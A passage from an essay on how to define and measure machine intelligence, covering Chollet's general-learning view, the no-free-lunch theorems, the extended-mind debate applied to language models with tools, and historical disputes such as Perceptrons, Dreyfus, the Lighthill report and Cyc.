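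Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence must specify a range of tasks, and he proposes the tasks that matter to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since made a stronger case that human intelligence is general. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Chollet's work alongside Legg and Hutter's as examples of belief in one universal capacity, but that description fits Legg and Hutter much better. Chollet thinks people learn so quickly because they are born with assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space. He rejects both the view that the mind is a blank slate and the view that it is a collection of special-purpose programs.

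Chollet also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats guessing when averaged over every possible problem. The theorems seem to undermine the idea of a general learner. For example, suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, "repeat the last digit" is right for exactly four of them, and so is every other rule, including "do the opposite".

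But most of those possible problems have no pattern to find. Newell and Simon had already pointed out that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can search for them more intelligently than another, and any difference in results is luck. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple. Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they give simpler environments more weight.

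*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives a version of the no-free-lunch argument that is harder to dismiss, because it does not average over patternless problems. For every learner, there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. This rules out a learner that is best at everything, but the general-search view only needs one that does well across the wide range of problems people meet.

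The theorems do imply, though, that a general learner has to start with assumptions that suit its world, and those assumptions are a kind of knowledge. Accepting this brings the general-search view somewhat closer to that of Cosmides and Tooby. The remaining disagreement is about how few and how broad the built-in assumptions can be.

### The Bitter Lesson and the need for knowledge

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), thinks researchers should build very little of their own knowledge into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that the history of AI favours general methods that can use ever more computation. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building researchers' understanding of the subject into programs helped at first, but those programs later lost to simpler methods running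 on more powerful computers. Search and learning were the two methods that seemed to keep improving with more computation, so Sutton wanted researchers to build systems that can make discoveries rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered.

In 1976, Newell and Simon, though they believed in search, wrote that experience had made brute-force search look much less promising for chess than it once had. Twenty-one years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. But Chollet concludes from that match that building a chess champion taught researchers how to play chess by computer and little else. Sutton and Chollet can both be right, because Sutton is talking about which methods win and Chollet about whether winning is evidence of intelligence.

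Someone who agrees with Lenat and Feigenbaum would say that search without knowledge is hopeless, and this is true of blind search. With ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step sequences, and this combinatorial explosion soon makes the search too large for any computer. But hardly anyone who believes in general search defends blind search, and a system can get the knowledge it needs in several ways.

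One way to reduce search is to describe the problem differently. Newell and Simon take a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing, which leaves 62 squares, and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover it if each covers two adjacent squares. Trying every arrangement would take "heavenly patience". But the dominoes can't cover the board, because each one covers a square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. Writing in 1976, Newell and Simon admit that this may only move the search from possible arrangements to possible descriptions of the problem, and that nobody knew much about how to search for descriptions.

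Another approach is to start with a few broad assumptions. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduces AlexNot, a program with no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle by repeatedly altering its candidates, guided by basic notions such as objects and movement. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of grid puzzles that each have a different hidden rule. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time, which cost $0.000035.

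That result is impressive for the price, but almost 87% of the puzzles remain unsolved. It is also evidence for search combined with a little knowledge rather than for search alone. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with a neural system that had won the previous year's competition, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that the two approaches work better together.

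A third way is to learn from data, as modern networks do. This answers the objection that a general method must lack knowledge, but it does not show that knowledge is unimportant. If a learner becomes useful only after learning from most of what people have written, someone can still attribute its usefulness to the knowledge in that writing.

### Optimists and pessimists about language models

Sutton made a version of that objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. LLMs use a general training method and a great deal of computation, as Sutton recommended in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton granted the computation but pointed out that LLMs also take in huge amounts of human knowledge. In Sutton's view, they learn to imitate what people say rather than finding out by experience which actions achieve a goal. Sutton expected systems that learn from experience to overtake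 LLMs, which would make LLMs another case of the bitter lesson.

Others who value generality have concluded that LLMs already have it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading models of the time could handle tasks their developers had not trained them for, often from instructions or examples in the prompt. Their position doesn't fit the general-search view perfectly, because they preferred to score general intelligence on many dimensions rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. Oldenburg and colleagues describe a more straightforward argument for optimism: if larger models steadily improve at very different tasks, they may be converging on one universal algorithm.

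ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes an intermediate position. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It accepts that models that reason at length before answering have some fluid intelligence, but argues that they can automate work only in domains where they already have enough knowledge and where developers can give them exact feedback on whether an answer is right.

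Mathematics is such a domain, because a computer can check a proof. LLMs' mathematical results are therefore weaker evidence against the foundation's position than they might seem. A model that mastered an unfamiliar subject, with no reliable grader and about as much practice as a person needs, would be better evidence. The foundation overstates the contrast when it writes that human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". A chess grandmaster, for example, relies on tens of thousands of familiar patterns and would reason much less well about a new game.

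Researchers who agree that intelligence is general learning ability can still disagree about whether an LLM has it, partly because they disagree about where the learning happens. In Chollet's 2019 terms, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a "skill program" that it produces. If a deployed model is only a skill program, its skills are little evidence that it can acquire new ones. If it also works out new methods while it answers, it is itself a learner, and what matters is how efficiently it learns.

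### Why one clean failure can matter so much

Chollet quotes René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that machines might do some things as well as people, or better, but would inevitably fail at others, which would show that they were not acting through understanding. The argument makes sense if understanding is one general ability, because a system that has it should be able to use it on other problems too.

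If intelligence is one general ability, a single failure can be strong evidence that a system lacks it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with the general ability would solve a certain new puzzle 95% of the time, while a system with only a large stock of learned tricks would solve it 30% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after one failure, put the chance that the system has the general ability at about 7%. On the skill-stack view, the same failure would hardly change anyone's estimate of the system's other skills.

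The failure is strong evidence against a general ability only if the system could read the problem, had the knowledge it needed and had enough room to work. Suppose a confusing answer format would make even a system with the general ability fail 35% of the time, while a system without it still fails 70% of the time. The estimate then falls only to about 33%. This is why someone who holds the general-search view would find it especially important to run checks like the one by Balter and colleagues, which tested whether models could read the numbers they were multiplying.

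The problem must also be one that a general ability should cover. Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks to which human intellect is poorly adapted, because it requires a large working memory. Few people would call someone unintelligent for failing to do it in their head, and an LLM with no room to write out its working should get some of the same allowance. A failure on a puzzle that most people can solve after seeing three examples is much harder to excuse.

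## Intelligence as a mind working with tools

Almost everyone who has to multiply two ten-digit numbers uses pen and paper. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The extended mind* (1998) that the paper can be part of the thinking, although the natural description is that the person does the thinking and the paper stores the results.

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated these times and found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the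 button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking. But the button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull.

Clark later called the rule behind this argument the parity principle. Under this principle, a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside.

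### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers also argue that a person's beliefs can be stored outside the head, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers more contentious than their claim about processing. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would accept that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook guides his actions much as memory guides hers.

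Clark and Chalmers reject the reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because this explanation has "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by her belief that the address is in her memory, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically. They also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to the wrong street, and the simplest explanation is that he has a different belief.

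They did not think that everything a person can look up is part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

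Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the fourth condition, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark used only the first three. A book in a home library doesn't meet them, and neither does Google on a phone, because people don't automatically believe what they find with it.

### Systems of people and instruments

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied thinking that involves many people as well as tools. In *Navigating US Navy Ships*, Hutchins recalls going to sea on several ships to see how crews navigated from the bridge. Near land, a team of up to ten people worked out the ship's position about every three minutes. Two people stood on opposite sides of the ship and took compass bearings on three landmarks. Others drew the bearings as lines on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Two lines are enough to fix a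 position, but the team used a third to catch mistakes, since accurate lines should all cross near the same point.

Nobody on the team had to do the whole job or picture the geometry in their head. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins concluded that such a team is itself a cognitive system, with different cognitive properties from its members. For example, a team with a good checking procedure can be more reliable than anyone in it, so testing each sailor alone would not show how well the team navigates.

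In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people with complex problems. The report treats a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system, and attributes the amplified intelligence to the whole system. Engelbart wanted to design better systems of this kind.

To illustrate the value of tools, Engelbart and other researchers tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, which was slow, imprecise and tiring. Engelbart suggested that if people with brains as powerful as ours had never had a better pencil, the effort of writing would have discouraged them from doing long calculations and developing carefully reasoned arguments.

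Better tools also affect more than the task they were made for. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that could quickly copy passages from old drafts. Writers could then put down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so the machine would change how they developed ideas as well as how fast they typed. To benefit this much, they would have to reorganise their work around the machine. Engelbart called the ability to choose, order and supervise the steps of a job the "executive capability".

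### Coupled to a mind or part of one

In the best-known objection to the extended mind, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. They call this the "coupling-constitution fallacy" and illustrate it with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Similarly, the nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle but are not part of it.

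Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that cognitive processes must involve content that does not derive from convention. Inga's brain states have meaning without anyone agreeing on it, while the words in Otto's notebook have meaning because people have agreed on what words mean. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from tools. Human memory has regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, and they doubt that anyone will find similar laws covering people together with their notebooks, photo albums and tattoos.

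Clark replies that neither the notebook nor a single neuron thinks by itself, and that what matters is the role each has in the whole system. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words in them get their meaning from convention. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication". Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge of fallacy, but, unlike Clark, they require the system as a whole to take responsibility for its meaningful activity.

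Another defence is that tools complement the brain by doing what it does badly, so they do not need to resemble anything in it. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theories that emphasise this. This defence fits a calculator better than the parity principle does, since nobody's memory or imagination works like one.

Adams and Aizawa are right that close interaction with a tool is not enough to make it part of the mind, and they need not share the intuitions about implants and Martians on which the parity principle depends. But one can judge how capable a system is without settling whether its tools are part of a mind. Embedded cognition, a rival view, accepts that thinking can rely heavily on the environment. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, its supporters deny only that parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. They could still agree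 with Clark that an accountant's work with a spreadsheet is the best guide to how well the accountant will do the job. The tool-extended view requires only that the ability belong to the accountant and the spreadsheet together.

### Clark on language models

Clark has since extended the argument to AI. In a 2023 book, he described neural networks that use an external memory, such as a map of the London Underground, as "extended computing" systems. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) quote this description in *ChatGPT, extended* and ask whether an LLM with a searchable library is a similar case.

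The paper's example is Digital Andy, which Smart and colleagues built from GPT-3.5 and 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app searches the publications for the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Given a standard prompt without these passages, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name, but with the passages it correctly described the man with the notebook.

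But the model also identified Otto without the passages when the prompt told it to impersonate Clark, so it already had some of the information. Smart and colleagues do not think this matters much. If Inga relied on a notebook for an address she could also have remembered, the notebook would still guide her the same way Otto's guides him.

They were more concerned that the app, rather than the model, starts the search. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy only receives what the app has found. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although according to a note this is the view of the lead author, Paul Smart, and not all the authors agree. The problem does not arise in newer systems that let the model search when it expects its own answer to be poor.

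Smart's requirement seems too strict if it means the model must start every retrieval. People often remember things without trying to, and those memories are still theirs. It matters more whether the model can get information it turns out to need. Digital Andy could not request another passage if the app chose badly.

### Four aids for an AI system

Suppose a bakery uses an LLM to plan its morning deliveries, and the model has four aids. Its harness keeps the reasoning the model wrote earlier in the morning, including its conclusion that a closed bridge rules out the usual route. A file stores the model's notes from day to day, such as a reminder that one café is shut on Tuesdays. A code interpreter runs any program the model writes. The model can also use a route planner that a human engineer wrote specifically for this bakery.

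It is controversial whether a model can believe or consciously accept anything, so here "accepts" means only that the model acts on the information without checking it further. Clark and Chalmers's four conditions then give roughly these results:

| Aid | Does the model regularly use it? | Is it easy to use? | Does the model accept what it gets? | Did the model accept the content earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
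| Retained reasoning | Yes, while the harness keeps it | Yes, it is already in the model's input | Usually | Yes |
| Notes file | Only if the model consults it habitually | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the model wrote the note |
| Code interpreter | Only if the model recognises when to use it | Yes, if the model can program | Usually | It wrote the program but had not seen the result |
| Engineer's route planner | Only if the model recognises when to use it | Yes | Usually | No |

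Retained reasoning has the strongest case for counting as part of the model's mind. One could even argue that it isn't a tool, since an LLM that reasons at length does much of its work by writing text and then reading it. Deleting that text is more like giving Inga amnesia than taking away Otto's notebook. The case is weaker if the harness removes old reasoning to save space. The model might then send the van to the closed bridge, even though it had worked out an hour earlier that the van couldn't cross.

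The notes file is closest to Otto's notebook, but Otto almost always checks his notebook before acting, whereas a model may write excellent notes and never read them. One could measure this by counting how often the model records that the café is shut and still plans a Tuesday delivery there.

Other people may also be able to edit the file. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the extended mind partly because notebooks are in a shared space, where others can tamper with them, while the parts of a brain have evolved to cooperate. Clark accepts that information from a shared space often needs checking but denies that people are so cautious about everything they perceive. In the bakery example, there is a stronger case for counting the file as part of the model's memory if only the model can edit it than if any supplier can.

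The conditions fit the code interpreter less well, because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for stored information and an interpreter carries out a process. Adams and Aizawa make a similar complaint about the pencil, since a mathematician doesn't really retrieve information from it. The parity principle is more useful here. If part of the network carried out the steps of a program, we would probably count that as part of the model's processing, so we should count the interpreter too. The model also has to supply the interpreter with a method. For example, it writes the code to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, though it may have memorised the method.

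### When someone else has solved the problem

The engineer's route planner meets the first three conditions as well as the interpreter does, if the model uses it regularly. It fails only the fourth, which Clark and Chalmers considered doubtful and Clark later left out. But the engineer worked out how to plan the bakery's routes, and the model may only have to enter the day's orders.

The philosopher Terry Dartnall raised a similar problem. Someone with a chip in their head that contains a treatise on nuclear physics doesn't therefore know nuclear physics, and the treatise might even be in a language they can't read. Clark answers that people can learn a Latin text by heart without understanding it, and that we may still count this as some kind of knowledge. That is a fair answer about what belongs to a mind, but someone who can recite a physics textbook can't necessarily solve a new physics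 problem.

The route planner can therefore be part of the system that plans deliveries, but it is not evidence that the model could have worked out how to plan them. Clark and Chalmers write that using the world to think calls for a "spread of *epistemic credit*", and here much of the credit belongs to the engineer. Someone who holds the general-search view would go further and count the planner as built-in knowledge, which lowers a system's measured intelligence in Chollet's formula.

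However, a system still deserves some credit for using methods that others invented. Very few people could have invented long multiplication, but people who are taught it can use it intelligently. How much of the particular solution a tool contains matters more than who invented the tool. An ordinary calculator contains nothing specific to deliveries, a general route-planning program contains some of the solution, and a planner with the bakery's streets, customers and van built in contains most of it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what engineers put into the harness.

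Changing the task can separate the model's contribution from the engineer's. Suppose the bakery buys a second van, but the planner can handle only one. If the system notices the problem and divides the customers between the vans, or writes a new planner, it has done something the engineer did not do for it. If it keeps sending one van to every customer, its earlier success came mostly from the engineer's work.

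### What failures mean if tools count

On the tool-extended view, a model's failure without tools is weak evidence about what it can do with them. Smart and colleagues discuss a 2020 case in which GPT-3 correctly solved *x* + 4 = 10 but answered 50,000 for *x* + 40000 = 100000. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who reported the error, advised people to use a phone app for their maths. Smart and colleagues point out that a person with a phone is also using a tool, so it seems reasonable to let an LLM use one.

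Testing a model without its tools can still be useful. Trott notes in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* that it makes sense for finding out which abilities can emerge from training on text. Clark and Chalmers also accept that the resources people carry everywhere, which they call the "Naked Mind", are worth studying in their own right. Testing the model alone may also help predict what will happen when a tool breaks. But it is a poor guide to how a system performs with its tools, just as testing Otto without his notebook would reveal little about how he gets around New York.

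Failures to choose, build or check tools are much more serious. They are failures of what Engelbart called the executive capability, and they can affect any job that involves tools. If the bakery's model sends a van to the closed bridge because it didn't read its own notes, a better route planner won't solve the problem. The model described earlier, which got every multiplication wrong even with a calculator, had this kind of fault.

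This might suggest that only the executive part is really intelligence and the rest is equipment. Keith Butler raised a similar objection to the extended mind, arguing that control always remains in the head. Clark replies that the same reasoning would exclude most of the brain from the mind. A person's long-term memories don't make decisions either, but a mind without them would hardly be recognisable. A system's knowledge and tools are therefore part of its ability, even though a system with bad control can use them badly.

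This view comes close to the general-search view when the system has to build its own tools. If no suitable tool exists, the system has to work out what kind of program would help, write it and check whether it works. Someone who holds the general-search view could call this the ability to find solutions to new problems. The main remaining disagreement is whether to give the system an interpreter during the test, and a system that repeatedly fails to build what it needs would do badly under either view.

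Checking a tool's results is harder to reconcile with the tool-extended view, because Clark's conditions require a person to accept what a resource provides more or less automatically. By that standard, a model that never checks its calculator's results is more closely integrated with it than one that looks for mistakes, but it is also more likely to accept a wrong answer. Close integration is therefore not a measure of intelligence. If a model redid every calculation itself, though, the calculator would save no work. A competent system should at least detect results that can't be right, such as a 4,000-mile route for a van that has to be back by noon.

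## Which failures mattered in earlier disputes, from 1965 to 2019

People who hold different views of intelligence take different failures seriously. Researchers have been making these judgements since the 1960s, and enough time has passed to check the older ones. The critics were usually right that a system had failed, but they were much worse at predicting what else would fail with it.

### Perceptrons

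A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built one called the perceptron, which learned to classify patterns on a grid of light sensors. Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) later became the standard explanation for why most researchers gave up on such networks.

The simplest problem in the dispute is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single output unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and gives 1 only if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It then has to meet four conditions:

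- Neither input on: 0 ≤ *t*
- Only the first on: *a* > *t*
- Only the second on: *b* > *t*
- Both on: *a* + *b* ≤ *t*

The middle two conditions give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't help.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives an example in which this "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If the inputs have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the totals for the four input combinations are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output unit switches on only when exactly one input is on.

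Rosenblatt's perceptron did have a middle layer, but the connections leading into it were fixed. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the grid each middle unit would need as input. They proved that, to tell whether the number of black squares is odd or even, at least one unit must take input from the whole grid. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, a perceptron with a 100 × 100 grid needs units that each take input from many hundreds of points. This defeats the purpose of the design, which was to combine many small, local observations.

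Their proof for units that each cover only a small patch uses the exclusive-or argument. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the total add up. Each change alone must push the total over the threshold, so both together push it further over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

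These results are theorems and remain true. For networks with several trainable layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. Rosenblatt and others already knew that more layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train them.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, so a model of human perception doesn't need to be able to. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who led another neural network group, told Olazaran that the proofs were largely irrelevant because his group was working with much more sophisticated networks. The networks were more sophisticated, but the group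 had trouble training them and had moved on to antennas and telephone systems before the book came out.

Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary step-by-step program could test whether a figure is in one piece, using very little memory. For someone like Minsky, who thought minds need many mechanisms, this is a reason to add another mechanism. It is a reason to abandon neural networks only if one also thinks intelligence lies in the other mechanism. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe two schools, one that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and one that took learning. Someone who holds the general-search view could have joined either.

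In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Networks with hidden layers could then learn exclusive-or and much more, and today's LLMs are also trained with backpropagation.

Olazaran argues that nothing in the critics' case was compelling in itself and that they won because they had stronger allies and funding. The timing supports some of this. Neural network research was already in trouble by the mid-1960s, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute dropped it to work on a mobile robot called Shakey, and Rosenblatt never got the money for a large machine. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), he adds that reading the proofs as the end of neural networks reflected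 the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules. His argument is persuasive about the word "sterile" but much less so about the theorems, since no amount of funding would have let a single unit compute exclusive-or.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Hubert Dreyfus's brother worked, soon hired Dreyfus to assess the AI work that Newell and Simon led there (Brey 2001).

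In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that early success had been followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with Cliff Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus considered machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million, the clearest failure.

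Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause, which he illustrated with danger in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether checkmate is coming, and some of those depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program must either cut the definition short and play crudely or follow it in a circle, whereas a person makes "danger" only as precise as the next move requires. Dreyfus called this ability ambiguity tolerance and argued that digital computers inherently lack it.

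Papert, who was at MIT with Dreyfus, responded furiously in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of collecting the difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs and declaring them obstacles for every possible program. He also objected that Dreyfus had never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity would do better.

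By then Dreyfus had lost a game to Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert takes credit for arranging the match, but according to the Chess Programming Wiki, someone called Sussman brought Dreyfus over for a friendly game. Simon called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". The game was hardly a test of mastery, since Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017).

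A newsletter printed the moves alongside the RAND paper's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this was a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. He was right about that sentence, and later retellings have been unfair to him. According to CASTAC's anthropology blog, he believed that a computer could not beat even a child, but the paper only reports that one program had lost to a child. However, he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do was "near", which does sound like a prediction.

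Papert therefore asked whether Mac Hack counted as a significant development. If it didn't count, because it wasn't a world champion and didn't think like a person, then Dreyfus was only denying that computers would be superhuman. If it did count, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable.

Dreyfus's theory of intelligence doesn't fit neatly into one view. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a continuum. He divided it into four areas and thought only two could be programmed, so success at logic was no evidence about language. That resembles the skill-stack view. But he also thought computers lacked the same few human abilities wherever they struggled, which is more like a single large gap. His practical advice fits the tool-extended view, because he wanted people and computers to work together. He expected that a chess player who could leave the counting of alternatives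 to a computer would be a formidable opponent.

The boundary Dreyfus drew has not held. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four fields except problem solving, and LLMs' mathematical results have since made that exception hard to defend. Dreyfus's doubt that anyone could reduce everyday skills to explicit rules has held up better, since most of the later progress in translation and pattern recognition came from networks that nobody had given such rules. He also quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion of a machine whose parts would not carry out "simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a neural network, but these networks run on digital computers, which counts against Dreyfus.

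### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council wanted an outsider's opinion of AI and asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the nervous system, but he considered the work in between, on general-purpose robots and problem solvers, a failure.

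The main reason Lighthill gave was the combinatorial explosion. General methods for proving theorems had failed because of it, and programs succeeded only when people supplied a lot of knowledge about the problem. The best chess programs played about as well as experienced county club players in England, but they judged positions with a formula that people had worked out, so he wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human".

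This conclusion depends on something like the general-search view, since it assumes that a machine deserves less credit when people supply its knowledge. Lighthill's best example of a program that succeeded through detailed knowledge was Dendral. Lenat and Feigenbaum later used the same program to argue that specific knowledge makes a system competent. All three agreed about why Dendral worked, but Lighthill saw in it the failure of AI's main ambition, while Lenat and Feigenbaum saw the way forward.

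John McCarthy, a founder of the field, replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that a heuristic is, by its usual meaning, a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked AI's own scientific aim of studying problem solving independently of applications and brains. For example, experiments with chess programs had shown that most errors came from failing to examine a line of play rather than from misjudging its final position.

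Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that was built with conventional engineering. Regulators had accepted that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI. I think this is the best point in the exchange, because it shows that a very low failure rate can depend on how much engineers have simplified the environment.

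McCarthy was also dissatisfied with the state of AI. He complained about inventors who thought they had found one formalism for every problem, citing the General Problem Solver as an example, and about papers that announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978. He lost the bet when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program that year.

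According to the introduction to the report's online edition, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Lighthill described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks. He also reported a widely held view that no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. The combinatorial explosion remains a problem. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, still searched, but it used trained networks to choose which moves to examine.

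### Expert systems and Cyc

The builders of expert systems in the 1980s did what Lighthill had recommended, choosing narrow subjects and putting in a great deal of knowledge. Some of the systems were useful, but they could fail absurdly just outside their subject. McCarthy's 1984 paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* gives an example. MYCIN, a program that recommended treatment for bacterial infections, would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before the course was finished.

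Someone with a strict skill-stack view could add a rule about cholera and consider the problem solved. McCarthy thought the problem was larger, because MYCIN had no representation of patients and doctors as people to whom things happen over time. Lenat also thought that single rules were not enough, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge that people share but don't bother to state, such as the fact that dead people stay dead.

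Lenat estimated in the mid-1980s that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. Three decades later, his team had spent well over 1,000 and entered more than 20 million statements. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became the broad foundation for other programs that Lenat had hoped for, and it never learned most of what it needed by reading.

It is hard to say when this became a failure, because Lenat could always reply that Cyc needed more knowledge. LLMs make it easier to judge. They learned a large amount of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone encoding it for them, and they are much less brittle than MYCIN. So Lenat seems to have been right that broad knowledge reduces brittleness, but wrong about how a machine could get that knowledge. Someone with the general-search view would emphasise the second point.

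### Deep Blue, Moravec's paradox and moving goalposts

Simon's chess prediction came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. Its win was awkward for several people who had expected chess to require more. McCarthy had written in his reply to Lighthill that master-level play would need the ability to recognise general patterns and to break a position into separate problems. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be too bored with chess to play.

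Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had supposed. AI researchers have long complained about such reactions, because a task seems to stop counting as intelligence once machines master it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Papert's question to Dreyfus about Mac Hack was an early version of the same complaint.

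The complaint that critics move the goalposts is often justified, but not always. Hofstadter had held that only a generally intelligent system could play championship chess. Deep Blue was a counterexample, and the honest response was to give up that claim, since it would have been stranger to conclude that Deep Blue could hold a conversation. Critics who move the goalposts are much harder to defend if they never said what would count as success, or if they replace each passed test with another without explaining why the new one is better. For someone who thinks intelligence is many skills, the argument is largely irrelevant, because chess was just one skill that machines had now acquired.

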